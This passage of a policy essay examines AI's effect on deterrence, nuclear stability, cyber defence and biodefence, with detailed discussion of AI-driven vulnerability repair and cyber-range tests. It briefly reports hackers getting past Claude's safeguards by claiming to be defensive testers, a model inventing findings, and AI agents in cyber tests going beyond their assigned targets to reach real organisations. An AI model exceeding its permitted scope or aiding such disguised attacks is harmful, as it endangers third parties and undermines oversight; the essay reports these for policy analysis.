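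Other strategists would reduce the danger without relying mainly on promises. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whichever country is ahead in AI. Rivals have less reason to attack a data centre that can survive the attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also proposes resilience, along with assurances and mutual restraint, instead of threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects.

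### Nuclear forces and the time to think

The most dangerous shift would let a country destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that AI's effect on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. States protect that ability by hiding weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. Some analysts fear that AI could find these weapons by combining data from many sensors, or help build a missile defence that stops the missiles that survive a first strike.

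The attacker would need almost perfect results. Suppose a country has 100 hidden launchers, and its rival has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6 per cent, and on average five would survive, which could be enough to destroy several cities. But if the country had only 20 launchers, the chance of losing all of them would be about 36 per cent. Countries with small arsenals are therefore more vulnerable to better surveillance. Even the larger arsenal might not be safe if a single breakthrough exposed every launcher at once, because the chances of losing each launcher would no longer be independent.

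Fearon doubts that AI will make such an attack possible. Rendall and colleagues cite his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), where he argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and that even an AI far more capable than humans would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. For example, a country that feared detection could deploy decoys or move its launchers more often. This is probably the best reason to doubt that a lead in AI would quickly become total military dominance.

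However, a country may act on a fear that turns out to be wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that worries about a first strike could make governments quick to use their weapons in a crisis. Surveillance that deters an invasion by revealing tanks can therefore be destabilising if it also reveals missile launchers. A government that thinks its missiles are visible may feel it has to fire them before it loses them.

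Faster decisions are also less desirable in deterrence. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, so he did not report the alert as a confirmed attack. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alert. If the warning had gone straight to a computer that controlled the response, Petrov would have had no chance to question it.

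CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the concern that interacting autonomous systems could start a "flash war" before anyone can intervene. Such a war could start without a malfunction. NDU Press (2023) distinguishes accidental escalation, which nobody intended, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but does not realise how its rival will see the action. Better engineering might prevent a faulty drone from opening fire, but it would not stop a working drone from doing something its owner didn't know a rival would treat as escalation.

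Supporters can reply that AI might have recognized the reflected sunlight in 1983, and that quicker analysis gives leaders more time to think. That is plausible if governments use AI to check warnings and leave the response to people. Governments can wait if their forces would survive an attack, which is another reason hidden weapons matter. Countries that fear losing their weapons are least able to wait. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent.

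### Smaller wars

The deterrence case is mostly about governments deterring each other, but most current conflicts are civil wars. If drones reduce a government's losses, it has less reason to offer the rebels a settlement. Cheap drones may also help restart long-frozen conflicts between states. Lin-Greenberg cites Jason Lyall's argument that these drones make it easier to threaten punishment, which encourages states to break a stalemate.

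Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars could also draw in the great powers. They break the risk into the chances that great powers back opposing sides, that this creates pressure to escalate, and that diplomacy fails to contain it. They do not estimate these chances, so the figures here are hypothetical. If the chances are 20, 10 and 5 per cent, one small war has a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming a great-power war, and 60 independent ones have a combined chance of about 6 per cent. If faster fighting leaves less time for diplomacy and doubles its chance of failure to 10 per cent, the combined chance rises to about 11 per cent.

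No proxy war led to a direct war between the superpowers during the Cold War. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this partly to leaders having hours to make decisions, and to patrons having only loose control over the forces they backed, which let them deny involvement. AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide and make involvement harder to deny. But it could also help governments manage crises, and patrons may still find ways to deny responsibility. Kempkey and colleagues therefore judge direct escalation through proxy wars only "somewhat likely" to increase the risk of a great-power war.

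Smaller wars also let armed forces test AI and learn from each other's results. Supporters may see this as good for deterrence, since there is less disagreement about what a weapon can do once it has worked in battle. Cheap weapons could be especially useful to small states that cannot afford large armies, but armed groups that no government can easily deter can afford them too. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, although the skills that have spread from war zones so far are those of human operators rather than knowledge of AI.

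## Repairing software before attackers exploit it

A government can also attack a rival through flaws in the software that its hospitals, power companies and armed forces use. AI has become very good at finding such flaws, which gives defenders a chance to repair them first. These repairs could prevent a lot of damage, but probably not many wars, because cyber attacks have rarely led to war. Repairing flaws has also turned out to be much slower than finding them.

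### How cyber attacks relate to war

*Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, Jensen and Maness, 2018) catalogued cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that they seldom won concessions or provoked serious escalation. *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (Erica and Shawn Lonergan, 2023) offers several reasons why escalation is rare. Breaking into a well-guarded network can take months of secret preparation, so a government may have nothing ready when it wants to retaliate. The damage is usually limited and temporary, and secrecy makes it easier for both sides to play an incident down.

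Governments sometimes use cyber attacks as a substitute for force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an air strike, and American hackers reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. The Lonergans argue that such operations can help calm a crisis because they let a government respond without putting much pressure on its rival to retaliate.

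Other cyber attacks accompany a war. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It is unclear how much such attacks help an army. *Invisible Digital Front* (Kostyuk and Zhukov, 2019) studied earlier fighting in Ukraine and found little sign that cyber attacks changed what happened on the battlefield.

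*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) is less reassuring. It accepts that cyber operations can relieve pressure in calmer times, but argues that they become dangerous when both sides already expect a war. A state that fears losing its command network has a reason to strike first. The data in *Cyber Strategy* also end long before AI could find software flaws in bulk. Even if the chance that any one attack starts a war stays tiny, ten times as many attacks would mean roughly ten times the risk.

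Better cyber defence could make a surprise attack less tempting if the attacker was counting on disabling the other side's communications. It could also prevent much theft and disruption that would never have led to war. But it might occasionally make violence more likely, because a government that cannot sabotage a target with software may decide to bomb it instead. Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges without killing anyone.

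### From a flaw to a repaired machine

Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic launched in April 2026, is the largest public example of AI-assisted repair. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

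The first step is to find a possible flaw. In Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that the company's models find. Someone then has to confirm that the flaw is real, usually by reproducing it, and judge how serious it is. Anthropic has engaged six outside security firms to do this.

Whoever finds a flaw then reports it privately to the people who maintain the program. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, describes the industry's convention of keeping a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. The delay gives users time to install the patch. Without the delay, attackers could learn about the flaw from the announcement or work it out by comparing the old and new versions of the program.

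The maintainers write a patch, which takes two weeks on average for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds. They need to test that the attack no longer works and that the rest of the software still does. Users then have to install the patch, and a flaw can remain open on millions of machines if they don't.

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so an attacker could have run a fake bank site that looked genuine. The maintainers have patched the library, but devices stay vulnerable until manufacturers build the new version into their products and owners install the update.

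### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025 is the best controlled test of how much of this work AI can do alone. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, describes the seven finalists' systems as fully autonomous. Organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and the systems searched 54 million lines of code for them.

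Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 per cent, and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semi-final a year earlier, they had found 37 per cent. DARPA says that the teams patched 68 per cent of the flaws they identified, but that is the share of all planted flaws. They patched about 80 per cent of those they found. These totals combine the results of seven systems, so a company that used one of them should expect to find fewer flaws.

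The teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists patches for 11 of the 12 flaws in Java programs, but for none of the six in C, a language common in operating systems. The systems had repaired planted flaws about equally well in both languages. Real flaws in C may therefore be harder to fix than planted ones, although six is a small sample.

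In the presentation, DARPA's figure of about 152 dollars per task is the cost of each success that earned points, whether a patch or just a demonstration that a flaw was real, so it is not the price of a repair. The teams spent 359,000 dollars in total on computing and language models and patched 43 planted and 11 real flaws, which comes to about 6,600 dollars per patched flaw. A single system would probably have cost less, because the seven teams were often working on the same flaws. Even 6,600 dollars is far less than the largest rewards companies pay for reports of serious flaws, which run to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

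DARPA then paid finalists to use their systems on important real software, and tracked how they worked with the software's maintainers. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 more flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### How much has Project Glasswing repaired?

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the dashboard's figures for 22 May. Anthropic (2026) has since updated them to 2 November:

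| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch has doubled, but the number still unpatched has grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers patched roughly 100 a month over this period. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no new flaws. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some minor flaws may not be worth fixing.

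VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at this security company, took it from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The ledger hides most details of a flaw until its secrecy period ends, which may explain the difference. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the criticism against Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that some of it was sound and some rested on a misreading. Garrity's comparison of 217 with all 37,966 findings is too harsh, because nobody has yet confirmed most of them or told a maintainer about them.

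The security expert Bruce Schneier's more basic objection, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), is that the company withholds details and expects people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this because it includes a digital fingerprint of each finding. Outsiders can later use the fingerprints to check that Anthropic did not alter its account, but they still cannot judge how serious the hidden flaws are.

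The results from Anthropic's partners are larger and harder to check. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July. Anthropic found another 5,500 by October by scanning open-source software. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that organisations have released more than 9,300 patches, and that only 33 organisations supplied the partner data. If each patch fixed one flaw, the patches would have fixed about 7 per cent of the total. If the partners had also used every patch on the 33,000 or so flaws rated high or critical, they would have fixed 28 per cent of those.

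Many partners are companies with paid engineers, so a shortage of volunteers cannot be the only reason for the delay. Some organisations move quickly when they control their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a tool based on a less capable model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this largely to companies fixing their own code.

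### What a slow repair costs

Suppose an attacker independently finds a given flaw with a probability of 5 per cent each month. The chance that the attacker finds it before a repair that takes n months is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw each month, the chance of finding it before it is repaired is 5 per cent if the repair takes one month and 26 per cent if it takes six. Health care organisations take 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to an American health research official in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. At the same monthly rate, an attacker would have about a 56 per cent chance of finding a flaw in a hospital's software before it is patched, compared with 10 to 14 per cent in other sectors.

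AI also helps attackers search for flaws. If it doubles their monthly chance of finding a particular flaw from 5 to 10 per cent, they have a 47 per cent chance of finding it during a six-month repair. Defenders would have to finish the repair in three months to bring that back to about 27 per cent. Finding flaws earlier is therefore of limited use if defenders don't also fix them faster.

The 5 per cent figure is illustrative and probably too high for most flaws. Garrity has tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he credits to Anthropic, and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Attackers may have known about more of them, but they have little use for most flaws. At 0.5 per cent a month, the risk over six months is about 3 per cent, which is still almost six times the risk over one month, so quick repair matters as much in relative terms.

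People do find the same flaw independently. VulnCheck describes one case in which the security company AISLE found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw. Anthropic's ledger also lists 1,654 duplicates, which it defines as findings that match another of its own. These mainly show that its models reported the same bugs repeatedly, though Garrity cites them as a sign that others are finding and fixing these flaws first.

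### Too many reports for too few people

The first bottleneck is confirming flaws. By 8 October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The second is maintainers' capacity to handle the reports. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic is only one cause of this load. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise in flaws that 21 large software organisations have disclosed.

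Reporting flaws more slowly eases the load on maintainers but leaves users exposed for longer. It is better to report the most dangerous flaws first, as Anthropic says it does, and to send a tested patch with each report. Checking a patch is usually less work than writing one, although maintainers still have to make sure it doesn't break something the AI overlooked. Anthropic also supports Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers sort reports.

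False reports also waste maintainers' time. Anthropic's outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but that rate includes real bugs that were already reported and others that maintainers will probably never fix. It also does not cover the 3,225 reports, almost two-thirds of the total, that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic gave a figure of nearly 5,000 in October, before it found that many of those reports were duplicates and withdrew some others.

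The maintainer of curl, a program that transfers data between computers, received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the outcomes of 34 of them. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and VulnCheck lists the other nine as undecided. Of the decided reports, the maintainer had to examine about four to find each real flaw. Curl is only one project and has been heavily examined, so false reports may be less common elsewhere.

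Anthropic's main response is OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project only if its maintainers ask. Maintainers decide when the reports arrive, but they also have to sort the true ones from the false, a task Anthropic could not keep up with. Reports would be easier to sort if each one included a working demonstration of the flaw and had been checked against earlier reports. Outside reviewers could then concentrate on projects that have no paid staff.

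### Equipment that nobody can update

Some flaws will never get a patch, perhaps because the manufacturer has closed or the owner cannot switch the machine off long enough to update it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* mentions vulnerabilities in logistics networks and old weapon systems. In the calculation above, the risk for equipment that is never patched keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

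Owners can still make these flaws harder to reach by putting an old machine on a separate network and requiring a second proof of identity from anyone who connects. They can also keep logs that would reveal an intruder. In its May update, Anthropic recommends identity checks, logging and safer default settings because they work even when a patch is late. Replacing the equipment is safer but far more expensive. AI might eventually make replacement cheaper by rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors.

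Developers can apply the same idea to software they still maintain by removing code that strangers don't need to reach. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely, Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental code that anyone could reach before logging in, even if the administrator had disabled the feature. The maintainers' first fix left two gaps. After a second fix, they had cut the code reachable before login by about a fifth without having to find any vulnerabilities in it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026).

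Relying on settings instead of patches can leave a system unprotected. In each of the 94 cases in that article's title, a combination of settings disabled a protection without any warning to the administrator. One server that was supposed to require a certificate from every visitor accepted connections from anyone because of conflicting options that had existed for 21 years. Administrators should therefore try connecting without permission to check that the system refuses.

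### Who is left undefended

Project Glasswing began with organisations whose software many others depend on. This is a sensible place to start, because one repair can protect millions of users. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and health care. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools. The project then had roughly 200 partners, at most about 0.1 per cent of that number.

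Anthropic has since opened its strongest models to more vetted security teams. Small clinics, local water companies and poorer governments may not have a security team. For them, a better model is less useful than software that updates itself, a supplier that keeps issuing patches, or a technician shared by several towns. DARPA has published some of the contest's systems for anyone to use, but someone still has to run them and deal with what they find.

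Repairs to open-source software reach people outside these programmes, but they protect a clinic's computers, for example, only once someone installs them. A patch for OpenSSH can protect servers in both Moscow and Washington, so a state can share it with a rival at little risk to itself, though its own spies may lose some access.

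## Why defensive and offensive cyber skills are hard to separate

Defenders and attackers both have to find a security flaw and show that it is real before they can fix or exploit it. A company that wants its AI model to help only defenders therefore has to decide how much of this shared work the model should do.

### One flaw, two uses

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a flaw in the login protection of a popular open-source tool for managing computers. Criminals found the flaw, probably with the help of AI, and wrote a short program to exploit it. They planned to use the program against many victims, but Google discovered it, told the tool's vendor, and may have prevented the attack.

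A security team working for the vendor would have started in much the same way, by reading the code, noticing the mistake, and writing a small program to check that the protection really failed. Without this check, it might have sent the vendor one of the false reports that waste maintainers' time.

The security team and the criminals take the same steps until the demonstration works. Then the security team, which has permission to test the software, reports the flaw and helps write a patch, while the criminals, who have no permission, run their program on strangers' computers.

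DARPA's contest gave teams points for showing that a flaw was real, because that helps defenders. In July 2026, the British and American governments tested much the same skill in Kimi K3, an open-weight model, to assess its hacking ability. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives a model a known flaw and measures how often it can build a complete exploit. A model that scores well could help defenders confirm that flaws are real or help attackers exploit them.

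### Four places to draw the line

A provider could let its model find and repair flaws but not write exploits. This would stop some misuse, but it would also stop defenders from using the model to confirm flaws or run penetration tests, in which a company pays people to attack its own network and report how they got in. Attackers already use software made for these tests. According to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), the security team for EU institutions reportedly detected attackers using ARTEX, an open-source AI system for penetration testing, against the European Commission. Microsoft has seen hackers linked to China and North Korea use it too. Refusing makes most sense for the few tasks that hardly any defender needs, such as writing software that holds a victim's files to ransom.

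A penetration test is legal only with permission, so a provider could instead check the target, for example by requiring users to prove that they control a website before its model tests the site. This works fairly well for live systems, but not for software that anyone can copy. The criminals in Google's case could have legally tested the program on their own laptop and then used what they learned elsewhere. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that AI agents in several organisations' cyber tests have also gone beyond their assigned targets and reached real people and organisations.

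Providers can also give more help to users they trust, but a user's description of their job is poor evidence that they can be trusted. Google has seen hackers pose as security experts when asking its Gemini model for help. Proof of identity is much harder to fake, though hackers can still steal an honest user's account. Many governments also employ people to protect their own networks and break into other countries', so even a correct identity may not reveal what someone plans to do. Anyone can download an open-source tool without an identity check.

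The remaining option is to divide an attack into stages, from first examining a target to achieving the attacker's goal. A model could help with the early stages, which look like ordinary security work, and refuse to help with the later ones. By then it may have done most of the difficult work. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled labour and a model does the first 80. The same staff could then carry out five times as many attacks. Refusing to help with the late stages would also hinder defenders, who need to rehearse them to check that their alarms go off.

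Combining these lines works better than relying on any one of them. If a model helps only verified staff test a network their employer controls, a criminal will find it hard to use against a stranger. But the same limits make it hard for volunteers to use the model to find flaws in other people's open-source software.

A rival government that runs the same software cannot see whether a state that finds flaws is repairing them everywhere or saving some for an attack. Even inspecting the AI model would not show which it is doing.

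### Testing the same models as attackers

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking skills on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing's repairs, became the first to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a second range, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started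 with access to them.

AISI also uses a set of shorter tasks to estimate how fast these skills are improving. It compares a model's success rate with the time each task would take a human expert. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task the best models could complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. The revision raised the implied growth in task length from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

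The trend before those two models is fairly robust, because leaving out any single model keeps the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The latest values are much less certain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, and only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks were too easy to show its limits.

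AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

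A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) also lists reasons the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was monitoring the network for intruders, one standard Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

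Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The result should therefore worry a small clinic more than a bank that monitors its network around the clock.

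These tests also bear on the risk of war. One reason the Lonergans give for escalation being rare is that a cyber attack can take months to prepare. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that AI could remove this delay, which would make cyber attacks far more useful in an invasion and leave less chance to calm a crisis. In September 2025, Withers treated AI that could run an entire operation as a future possibility. Breaking into a small simulated network in 15 hours is much closer to that than anything available when he was writing, though it does not show that AI can now run an entire operation.

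### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were carrying out defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic could not see everything the hackers did without Claude, so it may have overestimated the AI's share. Claude invented some of its findings, so the hackers still had to check them.

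Google's evidence that AI helped with the criminal exploit is indirect. The program contained long explanatory comments, like those in a textbook, and an official-looking severity score that the AI had apparently made up. Google is highly confident that the criminals used a model, though probably not Gemini, but the evidence doesn't show whether they would have found the flaw without one.

Several governments reported AI-assisted attacks in late 2026. WPXI's *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026) lists incidents in Canada, at Britain's welfare and pensions department, and at the European Commission, which first detected an attack on 22 October. Canada did not link its case to the other two or name the attackers. Its foreign minister confirmed a breach of one federal system, which handles export controls. *European Commission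 Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the Commission took some services offline but has no evidence that anyone stole data.

The Canadian government says that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities used in AI-assisted attacks are well known, and that AI mainly helps attackers find and use them faster. Nobody knows how many of these attacks would have happened without AI.

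### What a patch gives away

Speed matters most just after a patch comes out, because attackers can tell roughly where the flaw was from what the patch changed. Maintainers cannot avoid revealing this, since they have to release the patch for users to install it.

Suppose a million computers run the faulty program, and half of those still unpatched install the patch each month. If attackers need 30 days to work out the flaw from the patch, 500,000 computers are still vulnerable when they succeed. If AI cuts that to one day, about 977,000 are still vulnerable. To bring that down to 500,000, defenders would have to patch half of all the computers on the first day. These numbers support Haigh's advice to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, but a hospital that takes more than a year to install a patch is far from doing so.

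### Who gains when both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens if attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. They count the flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not, which security specialists call zero days. If a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, the expected number of zero days is:

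A × (N − D) / N

Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10 at random, the defender will probably have found one of the attacker's ten, which leaves the attacker with nine zero days. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the number falls to nine, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero. Extra effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because the two are unlikely to find the same flaws, and later helps the defender, who by then has found most of the flaws the attacker knows.

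The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If they use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would favour the defender. In the extreme case where both sides find the same 50 flaws, there are no zero days.

An attacker can still use a flaw the defender has found until it is patched, and Project Glasswing's experience suggests that patching can lag far behind discovery. Maintainers had patched only 12 per cent of the open-source flaws reported to them by November 2026. If each side finds 90 flaws but the defender repairs only 12 per cent of those it finds, the attacker has about 80 usable flaws, compared with nine if the defender repaired them all.

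Even a small number of remaining flaws can be too many. Suppose a network has 100 independent flaws and any one of them is enough to get in:

| Chance that defenders repair each flaw | Average number left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Repairing 95 per cent of the flaws in a system hardly changes whether a determined attacker can find a way in. Most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs. A second layer of protection also helps little until nearly all the flaws are repaired. If an attacker has to get through two such layers, the chance that both have a flaw is still about 99 per cent when defenders have repaired 95 per cent of the flaws, but only about 1 per cent when they have repaired 99.9 per cent.

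An attacker still has to find the remaining flaws, so these figures overstate the danger from an amateur. They are more accurate for someone with a very capable model and plenty of time.

New code makes it harder to eliminate the remaining flaws. Suppose programmers add ten flaws a month, and defenders repair half of all the flaws present at the end of each month. The number left after each round of repairs settles at ten. To reduce it to 0.1, defenders would have to repair about 99 per cent every month. If AI helps programmers write twice as much code of the same quality, the number left doubles. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win in the long run only if defenders find most flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

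Withers is less confident that defenders can keep up. He thinks AI has helped them more than attackers so far, but that this could change if the best models become expensive to run. An attacker can choose one promising target, while a defender has to protect everything. At $168 a run, testing 1,000 networks as thoroughly as AISI's was tested would cost $168,000, and defenders would have to repeat the tests whenever the networks changed. Cost is less of an obstacle for software that many organisations share, because one repair can protect them all.

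Attackers can also tolerate less reliable AI than defenders can. If an agent fails in nine attacks out of ten, the attacker still gets into one network in ten. A hospital could not use an automatic repair system that broke one computer in ten.

Withers argues that the balance between attack and defence varies from tool to tool, and that governments and companies can measure it and influence it through the research they fund and the tools they release. This fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which the result depends on how much progress defenders make. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether AI as a whole favours attack or defence.

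### Tools that favour defence

One way to judge a tool is to ask how much it would help someone who has no right to change the system. A tool that finds flaws would help that person a great deal, but one that prevents or removes flaws would help much less, because they would have to get into the system before they could use it.

Formal proof is the clearest example. Programmers write down what a program must do, then use software to check a mathematical proof that the code does it for every possible input. The proof can rule out whole groups of flaws, including ones nobody has thought of, so it might help defenders get past the 95 per cent in the table. An attacker who reads it mostly learns which flaws the program doesn't have. But the proof covers only the written requirements, and it may assume that the hardware and other programs work correctly. Producing a proof is also laborious, so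 the method suits a small program that controls access to a power station better than an entire office network. AI could widen its use by doing more of this work, since a separate program can check whether a proof is valid.

Programming languages that prevent memory errors are easier to adopt, but they would not have prevented the flaw the criminals found, which Google traced to a mistake in the program's logic. Google also reports that language models are particularly good at spotting such mistakes, which traditional scanning tools tend to miss. A formal proof could have caught this one, but only if someone had thought to require that the login protection have no exceptions.

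Automatic patching helps defenders most when it covers both writing the patch and installing it. Google uses one AI system, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to repair them. An attacker could also use the ability to find flaws, but the ability to repair them is much less useful to someone who cannot change the victim's software. Automatic installation shortens the time that machines stay vulnerable after a patch comes out. But owners have to trust the supplier, because a bad update would reach every machine just as quickly.

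Withers wants governments to fund AI research that helps defence more than attack, an approach known as differential technology development. The evidence so far suggests they should prioritise proving code correct, rewriting old code in safer languages and installing patches. This would help defenders more than better tools for finding flaws, because both sides already have good ones. A government could also share the results with a rival without giving it a new way to attack.

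## Detecting and countering biological attacks

A vaccine, like a software patch, can make an attack fail without threatening anybody. An aggressor has less reason to release a pathogen if the victim would notice it early, work out who was responsible and stop it from spreading. AI can help with each of these tasks, but it does much less to speed up laboratory work, manufacturing and official decisions, which are often the slowest steps.

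### Making an attack less attractive

Suppose a government would gain 50 from a successful biological attack, and would lose 100 through retaliation if the victim proved who was responsible. The victim has a 10 per cent chance of containing the outbreak and a 20 per cent chance of proving who caused it. The attack is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 25 to the government. If the chance of containment rises to 50 per cent and the chance of proof to 40 per cent, the attack is worth −15, and the government would do better not to attack. With only one of these improvements, the attack would still be worth 5.

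A terrorist group that does not fear retaliation would still expect to gain 25, so stopping it depends on containing the outbreak or keeping the pathogen out of its hands. The United States has deliberately left open whether it would answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, a former White House homeland security adviser, argues in *AI and the New Age of Bioweapons* (2026) that this policy no longer suits a world in which people outside secret state laboratories can make deadly pathogens.

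Biological attacks have been rare, so there is little evidence about what deters them. It is easier to find out whether each defence works.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories order DNA from companies that build it to a customer's specification. In synthesis screening, software compares each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and staff check the customer and any order that the software flags. The company then ships the DNA, refuses the order or reports it.

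Compliance has been patchy. In 2023, with the FBI's knowledge, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them.

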